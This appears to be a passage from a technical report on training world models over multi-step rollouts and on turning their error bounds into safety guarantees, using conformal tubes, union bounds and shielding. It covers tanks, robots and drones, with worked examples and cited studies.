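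Even a tiny error can ruin a long rollout. In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues fitted a linear model to recordings of a toy car on a slot track. The fitted model amplified errors in one direction by 1.2% per step, or by a factor of 38 over 300 steps. Its typical error over 300 steps was 0.54, on a scale where the track has length 1.

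### Penalising errors over several steps

The obvious remedy is to roll the model out during training and penalise its error at each step. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, used a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{h}\alpha_j\,\lVert \hat x_{t+j}-x_{t+j}\rVert^2 .$$

The rollout starts from the recorded state $x_t$ and uses the recorded actions, and each prediction $\hat x_{t+j}$ becomes the input for the next. The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. The training program differentiates the loss through the whole chain of predictions, so it can reduce an error at step 5 by changing the model's prediction at step 1.

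Two earlier groups gave all steps equal weight and found an improvement only for horizons of two to five steps. Benechehab and colleagues blame the equal weights. Later errors are usually larger, so they can dominate an unweighted sum.

A simple case shows why looking further ahead can help. Suppose a quantity shrinks deterministically by an unknown factor $\theta$ at each step, and a noisy sensor measures it. Someone who knows the starting value can estimate $\theta$ from the first reading, or estimate $\theta^2$ from the second and take the square root. For small noise, the second estimate has $1/(4\theta^2)$ times the variance of the first. This is less than a third for $\theta = 0.9$, because taking the square root shrinks the effect of the sensor noise. However, the second estimate is biased when the noise is large. In simulations, giving the two steps equal weight reduced the variance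 without adding noticeable bias.

### Training on the model's own states

A different approach keeps one-step training but adds the model's own mistakes to the data. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, called their method Data as Demonstrator:

1. Train a model on the recorded transitions.
2. Roll it out from the start of each training run.
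3. Pair each generated state $\hat x_t$ with the recorded state $x_{t+1}$, and add the pair to the data.
4. Retrain on the enlarged data and repeat. Keep the model with the lowest error on validation runs.

The added pairs teach the model to return to the recorded path. The method works with any learning algorithm, because it never differentiates through a rollout. Venkatraman and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, some model in the sequence predicts its own rollout states with an error close to the best available model's error on all the collected data. But even the best available model may have a large error if the real and added pairs contradict each other.

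For the slot car, the corrected model no longer amplified errors, and its typical error over 300 steps fell from 0.54 to 0.029. Over 50 steps, it fell only from 0.0125 to 0.0120.

The added pairs can be wrong when the system is random. Suppose the tank's recorded temperatures are 26.4 and then 15.4 degrees, and a rollout from the same start gives 26.9 at the first step only because it drew different noise. The method adds a pair in which 26.9 leads to 15.4, but a real tank at 26.9 degrees would cool to 15.7 on average.

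*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed a similar method for text. At each position, the training program keeps the recorded word with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with one drawn from the model. The model must still predict the recorded next word. Training starts with $\epsilon = 1$, which is teacher forcing, and gradually lowers $\epsilon$. The method contributed to a winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition. The survey *Machine Learning for Spatiotemporal Sequence Forecasting* (2018) describes later successes with video and traffic speeds.

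Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling has the wrong optimum even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Consider sequences of two readings. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the true distributions of the first and second readings, $P_{2\mid z}$ the true distribution of the second when the first is $z$, and $Q$ the model's versions. The objective amounts to minimising

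$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\Vert Q_1)+\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_{2\mid z}\Vert Q_{2\mid z})+(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_2\Vert Q_{2\mid z}).$$

The last term is the problem. When the program replaces the first reading with a draw from the model, the recorded second reading has nothing to do with that draw. The best prediction then ignores the input and gives the overall distribution $P_2$. If the model has the first reading right, the optimum is

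$$Q_{2\mid z}=\epsilon P_{2\mid z}+(1-\epsilon)P_2 .$$

For the machine that is hot on 10% of steps, the true probability that a hot step is followed by another is 0.9. The optimal model predicts 0.5 when $\epsilon = 0.5$, and its prediction approaches 0.1 as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, whatever the machine's current state. Scheduled sampling therefore ends at the lazy model, which misses a nearly certain failure. Huszár suggests that the method did well in practice because training stopped before it reached this optimum.

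Talvitie proves a related result with a coin that is flipped once and then stays as it landed. Half the time, a perfect model's coin lands differently from the real one. The model then correctly predicts that its own coin will not change, but the training loss counts this as an error because the real coin shows the other side. This can't happen in a deterministic system if the actions don't depend on the state. For that case, Talvitie shows that error measured on the model's own states bounds planning performance more tightly than one-step error does.

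### How squared error removes the noise

Squared error causes a different failure when developers apply it to a *sampled* prediction. Suppose the next state has true mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the model predicts mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the program draws $\hat x$ from the model and compares it with the recorded $x$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat x-x)^2=(\mu-m)^2+\tau^2+\sigma^2 .$$

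The expected loss is the squared bias plus the true variance plus the predicted variance. Training cannot change the true variance, but reducing $\sigma$ always lowers the loss, so the optimum is $\sigma = 0$. For the tank, the correct model has an expected loss of 0.72, while a model with the correct mean and no noise has an expected loss of 0.36.

Without noise, the tank model's rollouts settle into a cycle between 15.3 and 26.1 degrees and never exceed 28, but the real tank has a nearly 40% chance of exceeding 28 degrees within 1,000 steps.

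Singh found this loss in the released code of the quadruped model. At one step, each ensemble member predicted noise about 1,800 times smaller than the actual error. The model's developers had taken the low figure as a sign that the environment had little randomness. To check this, Singh trained the same output layer on artificial data with known noise. With the released loss, the predicted noise was 22 times too small and didn't follow changes in the true noise. With the ordinary Gaussian likelihood, the ratio of predicted to true noise averaged 0.98.

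The collapse doesn't depend on rollouts, since Singh's teacher-forced models used the same loss and collapsed at the same rate. But rollouts can add to the pressure to collapse, because noise from an early step may also increase the error at later steps.

Using a likelihood avoids the collapse when each prediction starts from a recorded state. Applying it to states sampled from the model brings back Huszár's problem, in which the model learns to ignore its input. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns by predicting rewards and values several steps ahead, but *A Note On Loss Functions And Error Compounding In Model-based Reinforcement Learning* constructs examples in which this kind of loss also fails in stochastic environments.

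### Scoring the distribution instead

The CRPS avoids the collapse because it gives credit for spread. To estimate it, the training program makes two predictions from the same start, $\hat x$ and $\hat x'$, with separate noise, and computes

$$\tfrac12|\hat x-x|+\tfrac12|\hat x'-x|-\tfrac12|\hat x-\hat x'| .$$

For a normal distribution with the right mean, the expected score is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

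which is lowest at $\sigma = \tau$. The correct tank model scores 0.34 and the model without noise scores 0.48.

A second rollout also solves the problem with the coin. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a perfect model has an expected CRPS of 0.25, which is better than the 0.5 of a model that always predicts heads. This is a counterexample to Talvitie's view that the problem affects any method that compares sampled rollouts from the model and the environment.

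Alet and colleagues trained the weather model FGN this way, with two samples per training example. They trained it first on single steps, then on rollouts of up to eight steps, which cover two days of weather. For the rollouts, they averaged the loss over the steps and differentiated through the rollout. They found training on rollouts "helpful, but not essential".

The training loss scores each place separately, so the realism of the weather maps depends on the network's design. At each step, the network draws just 32 random numbers, which affect the whole globe through the same learned parameters, so it can't easily vary one place independently of its neighbours.

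Adding up the CRPS at each lead time doesn't measure how the steps are connected either. The model that redrew its reading at every step would get the best possible score, even though the redrawing made it predict a breach in 63% of runs instead of 1%.

Two changes to training can reduce this risk. One is to start rollouts from many points within each recorded run and give the model the readings up to that point. A model that redraws a constant reading then does badly on the next step. The other is to score a quantity that depends on several steps, such as the highest temperature in the rollout. Its CRPS is best when the model predicts the correct distribution for that maximum, and a claim about a temperature limit depends on that distribution.

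### Predicting several steps at once

A model can also avoid feeding back its own errors by predicting a distant state directly. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained a model that takes a state and a sequence of actions and outputs the result of the whole sequence. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) trains on the end state alone. This also reduces the computation needed for long horizons, because the program never generates the states in between.

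Most safety claims depend on the intermediate states that a fixed-horizon model skips. Such a model also needs all the actions in advance, but a thermostat chooses each action based on the latest temperature.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed a model that can predict any number of steps ahead, up to a maximum. At each step of a rollout, the program picks a random number $k$ and predicts the next state from the state $k-1$ steps before the present one and the actions taken since. The policy can then choose its actions one at a time, and each predicted state depends on fewer earlier predictions.

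The method has a drawback for random systems, because a prediction from an earlier state ignores the random events the rollout has generated since then. Suppose a quantity changes by an independent shock of variance 1 at each step. If the program reaches the present state in single steps and then uses $k = 3$, it discards the last two shocks and draws three new ones, so the change from the present state to the next has variance 5 instead of 1. This hardly matters in a nearly deterministic system, but in a noisy one it could produce breaches that the real system would never have.

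### Reinforcement learning on rollouts

Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, use reinforcement learning to train a world model on its own rollouts. They start with Ctrl-World, which generates video from three cameras on and around a robot arm, five frames at a time. Each training step has four parts:

1. Starting from a real image, generate between 0 and 9 clips in sequence, choosing the number at random. This gives the model a history that contains its own errors.
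2. From that history, generate 16 different continuations.
3. Score each continuation by its similarity to the recorded video.
4. Move the model towards the five best continuations and away from the five worst.

The random length exposes the model to both slightly and badly damaged histories. On 11-second rollouts, the trained model's images were closer to the recording than Ctrl-World's in about 98% of cases. People comparing the videos chose the trained model's 174 times out of 217.

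Most of the benefit may come from the damaged histories. When Bardhan and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of history but had it reproduce the recorded frames, the results were almost as good as with reinforcement learning. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, predicted wrist-camera frames scored 0.710 this way and 0.721 with reinforcement learning. The evidence on judging robot policies is also thin, because the correlation with results on real robots rose from 0.796 to 0.822 over only three policies and three tasks.

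The reward also favours the most common outcome. Suppose a cup tips over in 10% of recordings, and the model starts with that probability. A continuation in which the cup stays upright resembles the recording nine times out of ten, so it usually gets the higher score, and training makes the model show tipping less often. A model that never showed the cup tipping would get a better average reward than the correct one. Most of these tests measure similarity to the recording, so they would not reveal that the model shows tipping too rarely.

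### When multi-step training helps

*Learning with Imperfect Models* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear systems, the choice between one-step and multi-step models depends on whether the model can represent the true dynamics. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to three methods: a one-step model trained with a one-step loss, a one-step model trained with a loss over several steps, and a separate direct predictor for each lead time.

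If the model receives the full state, all three methods approach the best possible forecast, with an excess squared error proportional to $1/N$ for $N$ training steps. The excess is smallest for one-step training, larger for the multi-step loss and largest for direct prediction. One-step training makes full use of the fact that the same rule applies at every step, and its targets contain only one step's noise. Direct prediction has to learn many more parameters.

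In the simplest case, a quantity keeps a fraction $a$ of its value at each step and gains noise of variance 1. With $N$ training steps, the excess error two steps ahead is $4a^2/N$ for the one-step model and $(1+3a^2)/N$ for the direct predictor. For $a = 0.6$, these are $1.44/N$ and $2.08/N$. Ten steps ahead, they are about $0.01/N$ and $3.3/N$. The second is more than 300 times the first, but with 1,000 training steps it is only about 0.2% of the forecast's unavoidable error.

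The order reverses if the model sees only part of the state, or a noisy measurement of it, and has no memory. More data can't remove the resulting error. For example, suppose a quantity keeps 90% of its value at each step, and half the variation in the sensor's readings is measurement noise. The best forecast multiplies the present reading by a number that depends on the lead time. The table compares those multipliers with the ones each method learns from unlimited data.

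| Method | 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead | 5 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct predictors (best possible) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| One-step model, one-step training | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| One-step model, loss over five steps | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The one-step model discounts the reading for measurement noise at every step, although the noise affects it only once, so the influence of the starting value fades much too quickly over the rollout. Training on five steps makes the long forecasts more accurate but the first one less accurate. A better solution is to give the model past readings so that it can work out the underlying value, which makes one-step training appropriate again.

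Somalwar and colleagues also tested controllers that plan with these models. In one partly observed system, only the controller using direct predictors kept the system stable. In a small nonlinear system, the methods ranked by prediction error in the same order as in the linear theory, with and without the full state. These results concern average squared error, so they don't establish which method gives the best probabilities of failure.

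Singh's comparison on the quadruped recordings fits the same pattern. At 368 steps, the teacher-forced models had 5.9 times the error of the models trained on rollouts, and the rollout-trained models had lower error on all ten held-out episodes. At one step, the teacher-forced models were slightly better on average, but only on six of the ten episodes, so that difference could be chance. The benefit of rollout training extended far beyond the length of the training rollouts, which was eight steps.

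The factor of 5.9 is mostly due to the teacher-forced models breaking down. On the two episodes where Singh made the comparison, these models had an error of 3.8 on a standardised scale at 368 steps, compared with 0.94 for always predicting the average state and 0.54 for the rollout-trained models.

A low one-step error can therefore be a bad reason to choose a model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on a navigation task, with one-step errors that differ by up to a factor of seven. For distant goals, planning with either of the two versions with the lowest one-step error worked worse than choosing actions at random. Those two versions also used three past frames, while the third used one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one-step accuracy.

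### Gradients, cost and rollout length

Models are hard to optimise over long training rollouts. If a model multiplies the state by $g$ at each step, the derivative of its $k$-step forecast with respect to $g$ is proportional to $k g^{k-1}$. At 100 steps, this factor is about 0.003 for $g = 0.9$ and over a million for $g = 1.1$. Distant steps therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient in the first case and dominate it in the second.

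Switching controllers cause another problem. The tank's thermostat is either on or off, so a tiny change in temperature usually doesn't switch it, and the derivative is zero. Gradients through the rollout therefore don't reflect the large jump at 20 degrees. Data as Demonstrator and the method of Bardhan and colleagues avoid differentiating through rollouts, but both still require generating them. For Bardhan and colleagues, generating rollouts was the most computationally demanding part of a two-day training run on eight high-end graphics processors.

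Long rollouts can also do harm early in training, because the model's predictions late in the rollout are too poor to learn from. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) bases the rollout length on the model's uncertainty. Training begins with 50 rounds of one-step training and ten rounds of 32-step rollouts. After that, a rollout stops when the ensemble's disagreement passes a fixed threshold, with a minimum of four steps and a maximum of 32. The rollouts get longer as the model improves. The table gives results for a simulated quadruped, averaged over three training runs.

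| Rollout length in training | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 32 | 0.314 | 0.429 | 100% |
| Fixed at 8 | 0.274 | 0.458 | 34% |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 28% |

Training on eight steps gave the best accuracy over 32 steps and the worst over 160. A developer who tested only over 32 steps would have chosen the wrong method for long rollouts. Most of the reduction in computation comes from using shorter rollouts, since a fixed length of eight steps already cuts computation by two thirds.

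### Average error and rare failures

A model can improve on all these average measures and still get worse at predicting failures. Suppose a tank model has the right mean but a noise standard deviation of 0.5 degrees instead of the true 0.6. Its expected CRPS is only 0.8% worse than the correct model's, but on a heating step from 15 degrees it underestimates the probability of exceeding 28 degrees by a factor of about ten. A training change that slightly improved the predicted means but narrowed the noise this much could easily improve the average score while making the risk estimate far too low.

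The penalty for leaving out a rare event is even smaller. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.0001 per step, and a model gives this a probability of zero. For a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, the expected CRPS is $p$ if the model ignores the event and $p-p^2$ if it has the probability right. The difference, $p^2$, is one in 100 million here, far too small to influence training, yet the machine has a 9.5% chance of breaking down within 1,000 steps. The log-likelihood is much more sensitive, because a single breakdown in the data gives this model an infinitely bad score. When rare failures matter, it makes sense to keep a one-step likelihood term in the loss alongside any score on rollouts.

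Huszár's analysis gives another reason for doing so. Maximum likelihood minimises the divergence from the true distribution to the model, $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)$, so a model too simple to fit the data exactly will cover everything in the data, even if it also generates things that never happen. Training for realistic samples is closer to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$, which penalises implausible rollouts but allows the model to omit some real behaviour. That may be worthwhile for image captions, but in a safety model the omitted behaviour could be the failures.

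Developers can also train on more examples from near failure, but they have to select them by starting state. Repeating every transition that starts above 25 degrees gives the model more training on those states without changing how often each outcome follows a given state. If developers repeated only the transitions that end in a breach, the model would learn to overestimate how often breaches happen.

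## Stating a safety guarantee for a whole run

A guarantee for the real system needs both a verifier's proof about the world model and tests of the model's error on recorded runs. The simplest way to combine them is to add their bounds. If the probability of failure under the model is at most $\hat p$, and the real probability exceeds the model's by at most $b$, the real system fails with probability at most $\hat p + b$.

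It is hard to find a $b$ that data can support. With the coupling bound, keeping $b$ to 0.2% over 50 steps requires a one-step total variation error of about 0.00004, which is too small to establish from most logs. Engineers can instead measure how far real runs stray from predicted ones and have the verifier leave a safety margin of that size.

### A tube around the predicted run

Consider a warehouse robot that takes ten steps per second. From a given start, the model predicts its path for the next 50 steps. A *tube* is a region around that path with its own width at each step. If every position in the tube is safe and the real run stays in the tube, the real run is safe. Therefore

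$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; P(\text{tube contains an unsafe state}) + P(\text{run leaves its tube}).$$

The verifier bounds the first term by calculation. *Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing the widths so that the second term is small, whatever the model's errors look like:

1. Fix a typical error size $\sigma_k$ for each step $k$, using runs that play no further part. For the robot, it might rise from 2 cm at the first step to 30 cm at the 50th.
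2. Give each of $n$ held-out runs a single score, its largest scaled error: $s_i = \max_k |x_k-\hat x_k|/\sigma_k$.
3. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest.
4. Let the tube extend $q\sigma_k$ to each side of the predicted path at step $k$.

With 999 held-out runs and $\alpha = 1\%$, $q$ is the 990th smallest score. If $q$ is 1.5, the tube extends 3 cm to each side at the first step and 45 cm at the last. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), a planning method that uses a learned world model, scores runs this way, taking the maximum over the coordinates of the predicted motion as well as over the steps.

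If the new run comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the lowest 990 with probability 99%. In that case no step has an error above $q\sigma_k$, and the whole run is inside the tube. The argument also holds for a poor model, but the tube will be wide, which makes it harder to verify that the tube lies inside the safe set.

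The 99% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so the coverage from any one set may be lower. With 1,000 calibration runs, the usual rule leaves nine outside the tube, and there is a 46% chance that the true coverage is below 99%. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) therefore states two numbers, a minimum probability that a new run stays inside the tube and the confidence that the true probability is at least that high. To have 95% confidence in 99% coverage, the engineers can leave only four of the 1,000 runs outside, which makes the tube wider.

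Coverage of 99% also doesn't limit how far the other 1% of runs can stray from the tube. A robot that leaves its tube by a centimetre and one that drives off a loading dock each count as one miss. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) distinguishes covering most of the probability from getting the shape of the reachable region right, and the latter requires further conditions on the geometry, the dynamics and the density of the data.

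A tube around a single path works poorly when several paths are likely. If the robot passes a pillar on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, a tube wide enough for both routes also contains the pillar. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) instead scores possible states with a generative model and keeps those that pass a calibrated threshold. The resulting region can have separate parts, one on each side of the pillar. However, the thresholds are calibrated separately for each step, which isn't enough to support a claim about a whole run.

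### One score per run or one interval per step

The usual way to get from steps to runs is the *union bound*, which adds up the chances of a miss. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses it for robot paths. If the interval at step $k$ contains the real state with probability at least $c_k$, then

$$P(\text{inside at every step}) \;\ge\; 1-\sum_k (1-c_k).$$

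For a total miss rate of 10% over 50 steps, each interval can miss only 0.2% of the time.

How much wider the union bound makes the intervals depends on whether errors persist. If the scaled errors are normal and independent from step to step, the union bound needs intervals of 3.09 standard deviations to each side and the single-score method needs 3.07. If each run has one error that stays the same throughout, as with an unknown constant in the dynamics, the single-score method needs only 1.64. The union bound still needs 3.09 because it adds the probabilities of a miss at each of the 50 steps, even though those misses all happen together.

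The single-score method also needs fewer calibration runs. With $n$ calibration runs, conformal prediction can't reach a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$. For a total miss rate of 10%, the union bound needs at least 499 runs to calibrate each step at 0.2%, while the single score needs at least nine. For a total of 1%, the union bound needs at least 4,999 runs and the single score at least 99.

### Conformal intervals with reachability analysis

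Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine these steps for seven simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane and flying a drone. They train a neural network to predict the next state and roll it out under the policy. They calibrate the errors with 1,000 trajectories, using both the union bound and a whole-run score. For each of 2,000 new starting states, they compute the tube and check whether it contains any unsafe states. They can check simple limits one variable at a time, but more complicated ones need software for verifying neural networks.

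If $V$ of the $N$ starts pass, their theorem gives

$$P(\text{safe run}) \;\ge\; \left(\frac{V}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

The square-root term accounts for checking only a sample of starts, $\alpha$ is the rate at which runs leave their tubes, and $\delta$ is the chance that the sample was misleading. With their settings of $\alpha = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $N = 2{,}000$, the bound can't exceed 83% even if every start passes, which still allows about one run in six to fail.

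On the cart task, their policy kept a high guaranteed probability of safety, within that ceiling, for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In two of the drone tasks, some comparison policies had guarantees over fairly long horizons, but only because they had learned to keep the drone almost still. A reach-avoid requirement would rule out that behavior.

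Some of the lost probability is easy to recover. The square-root term lowers the guaranteed probability by 3 percentage points, but when all 2,000 starts pass, an exact binomial calculation at 95% confidence lowers it by only 0.15 points. The largest loss is the 10% from $\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ would widen the tubes, so fewer starts would pass.

The theorem also assumes that the tube has its stated coverage from every start, whereas standard conformal prediction guarantees that coverage only on average over starts. The runs that leave their tubes could all come from starts that passed the check, so the safe calculation subtracts $\alpha$ from the fraction of starts that pass instead of multiplying that fraction by $1-\alpha$. If half the starts pass and 10% of runs leave their tubes, subtracting gives 40% instead of 45%.

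The union bound and the whole-run score gave nearly the same results in most tasks. Ma and colleagues explain that the errors were similar in size at all steps, which makes the best weights for the steps nearly equal. Large errors at different steps must also have occurred mostly in different runs, because errors that persisted across steps would still favour the whole-run score, even with equal weights.

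### When the policy changes after calibration

Conformal prediction requires the new run to be *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, meaning that reordering the runs would not change their joint distribution. Runs sampled independently from the same starting distribution, under the same policy and in the same environment, are exchangeable, as *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) notes for closed-loop trajectories. Runs under a new policy are generally not exchangeable with the calibration runs. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* states that its guarantee covers only the starting distribution and the policy that produced the data.

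*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that appears to offer a higher reward, and its world model predicts that the route is safe. But forklifts use the shortcut, and the model's training data never showed them there. The error measured in the corridor is still correct, but the robot's safety now depends on the model's error along the shortcut.

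Engineers can cause the same problem by using the tubes to improve the controller. If a tube touches a shelf and they reroute the robot, the new route produces runs unlike those in the calibration set. The environment can also change, even if the policy doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a million safe miles would be less reassuring if human drivers got used to autonomous vehicles and began driving more aggressively around them.

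For a small change of policy, the coupling argument limits the damage. Suppose the engineers keep the old tubes, and the new policy's choice of action differs from the old one's with probability at most $\rho$ at any step. The chance of leaving the tube within $n$ steps is then at most

$$\alpha + 1-(1-\rho)^n .$$

With $\rho = 0.001$ and 50 steps, this adds 4.9 percentage points, far more than a miss rate of 0.2%. Even $\rho = 0.0001$ adds 0.5 points. For tight guarantees, freezing the new policy and collecting new runs is usually better.

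### From 50 steps to 1,000

Suppose the warehouse engineers have frozen the controller and fixed the tubes. The verifier shows that all but 0.2% of starts give 50-step tubes that lie entirely inside the safe set. The engineers then record 1,500 new real runs, and none leaves its tube. At 95% confidence, the chance that a run leaves its tube is therefore at most 0.2%. The risk of failure in 50 steps is at most the sum of these two figures, 0.4%.

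The verifier's 0.2% is calculated from a known distribution of starts. If the engineers had instead estimated it from a sample of starts at 95% confidence, either estimate could be wrong, so they could claim only 90% confidence in the total.

A job of 1,000 steps consists of 20 such segments, and adding their risks gives 8%. This sum is valid only if later segments start from the same states as the test segments, with about the same frequencies. They may not, for example if the robot always started at rest in the test, because the second segment starts with the robot already moving. If some states are up to three times as common at the start of later segments as in the test, the risk of each later segment could be 1.2%, and the total 23%. If later segments can start from states that were absent from the test, the data give no bound. The engineers can avoid this problem by starting test segments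 at random moments during long real jobs, and taking each segment from a different job so that the runs are independent.

For this one requirement, testing whole jobs would give a better result from the same amount of driving. The 1,500 segments contain 75,000 steps, enough for 75 whole jobs. If none of those jobs failed, the risk per job would be at most 3.9% at 95% confidence, and this bound would not require a world model or a verifier.

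Tubes have the advantage of not being tied to one safety limit. If the warehouse raises the required distance from shelves from 10 cm to 20 cm, the verifier can check the same tubes against the new limit. The 1,500 runs remain valid as long as the robot drives as before. A single miss rate also covers any number of limits at once, because a run inside its tube meets every limit that the tube meets.

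### Checking a short window again and again

If sensors can observe the system while it runs, the model doesn't have to predict the whole run in advance. *Shielding* checks each proposed action just before the system takes it, and substitutes another if the predicted near-term risk is too high. Each check starts from a new observation, so errors in the predicted state don't build up over the whole run.

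*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) does this with DreamerV3, a world model that predicts compressed images. At each step of a video game, the method simulates 512 rollouts of the main policy, each 15 steps long. A second network, the *safety critic*, estimates later violations to extend the look-ahead to 30 steps. If at least 99% of the rollouts are safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses the action.

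The aim is a true probability of at least 90% that the next 30 steps are safe, after allowing nine percentage points for error. The theorem requires the model's one-step total variation error to be at most $0.09/30 = 0.003$ in every state, which Goodall and Belardinelli call quite a strong assumption. They suggest that it may be needed only in states relevant to safety. By the theorem's formula, 512 rollouts give about 75% confidence in the estimate, and 95% confidence would take 911 rollouts. The theorem doesn't cover errors in the safety critic.

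Even if every check is right, a 90% guarantee per window is weak for a long run. A system with constant risk that just meets it has a 97% chance of failing within 1,000 steps.

Shielding reduced violations in all five games compared with the same agent without a shield. Over 10 million training steps, the shield cut total violations from 427,476 to 10,936 in the best case and from 167,933 to 132,147 in the worst. These totals include early training, when the model and the backup policy had learned very little.

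Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, extended the method to simulated robots. In the main training runs, it had 41% to 63% fewer violations than an agent trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour. The new theorem requires the KL divergence in every state to be at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $n$ the look-ahead. This is stricter than necessary, because summing the divergence over the steps before applying Pinsker's inequality would give $\varepsilon^2/(2n)$, which is 30 times looser for a look-ahead of 30. When the shield overrides an action, safety depends on the backup policy having finished learning, which the theorem doesn't establish.

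An earlier method, SPICE (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022, *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*), uses algebra instead of sampling. It approximates the learned model near the present state by a linear one with a bounded error, then works backwards from the safety limit to find every sequence of actions that is safe for the worst errors within the bound. In the paper's example, a car has speed 0.9 and a speed limit of 1. Each step changes its speed by 0.1 times the acceleration, with an error of at most 0.01. The first acceleration must then be at most 0.9, and the first two must sum to at most 0.8. If the model's error exceeds its bound with probability at most $\delta$ per step, the state after $i$ steps is safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^i$, for $i$ within the look-ahead.

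A robot can be safe throughout the look-ahead window and still be heading for a violation it can no longer avoid. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot that steps onto a conveyor belt leading to a vat of acid beyond the look-ahead. The same can happen to the warehouse robot. Suppose it is moving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 1.5 metres away, and the shield looks half a second ahead. The robot will travel only one metre in that time, so the window is safe. But if it can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second, it needs two metres to stop, and a collision is already unavoidable.

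Short look-ahead may also explain some of SPICE's failures. SPICE had 73% fewer violations on average than a version with a network that predicts long-term safety, but more violations on three of the ten tasks. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the network may be better at detecting actions whose harm comes much later.

The remedy is to require that each window end in a *recoverable* state, one from which a trusted backup controller can keep the system safe. For the robot, this means always having enough room to brake. Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that the system will remain recoverable for the next two steps or so. If the verifier can't show this, the backup controller takes over while the system is still recoverable.

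The guarantee still weakens over a long run. New observations stop the prediction error from growing, but each step is another chance for an error that exceeds the safety margin. The backup controller needs its own guarantee, which is easier to provide if its task is short, like braking to a stop, than if it has to keep a plant running indefinitely.

### The objection from chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that no intelligence could predict a pinball's path beyond a few bounces, or the weather more than about ten days ahead. Critics of guaranteed safe AI conclude that nobody can build a good enough world model for the situations that matter.

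Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, which the verifier can take into account. The guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. Ammann adds that the model has to be *sound*, meaning that everything it implies is true, but doesn't have to be precise. A model can correctly imply that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

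This reply shows how a guarantee can remain true, but not that it will be useful. As with the coupling bound, even a small error per step leaves almost no guarantee over a long enough run. If the robot's tube grows until it fills the warehouse, the verifier can only bound the risk between 0 and 100%. Caution can also exclude useful things. Ammann suggests screening out any virus with a protein that might let it enter human cells, but acknowledges that this would rule out some helpful gene therapies. One commenter on the post calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to be informative. Ammann accepts that the approach is best suited to well-understood domains "not dominated by chaotic dynamics", such as power grids and supply chains, and doesn't recommend it for chatbots.

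Chaos doesn't rule out every long-range claim, however. Nobody can predict where a pinball will be in a minute, but it will still be inside the machine. Feedback can also stop errors from growing. Suppose a robot's distance from its path doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it:

$$x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k .$$

Without control, a deviation of 1 cm grows to more than 10 metres in ten steps. If the controller measures $x_k$ to within 1 cm and sets $u_k$ to minus twice the measurement, the deviation stays within 2 cm after the first step, however long the run.

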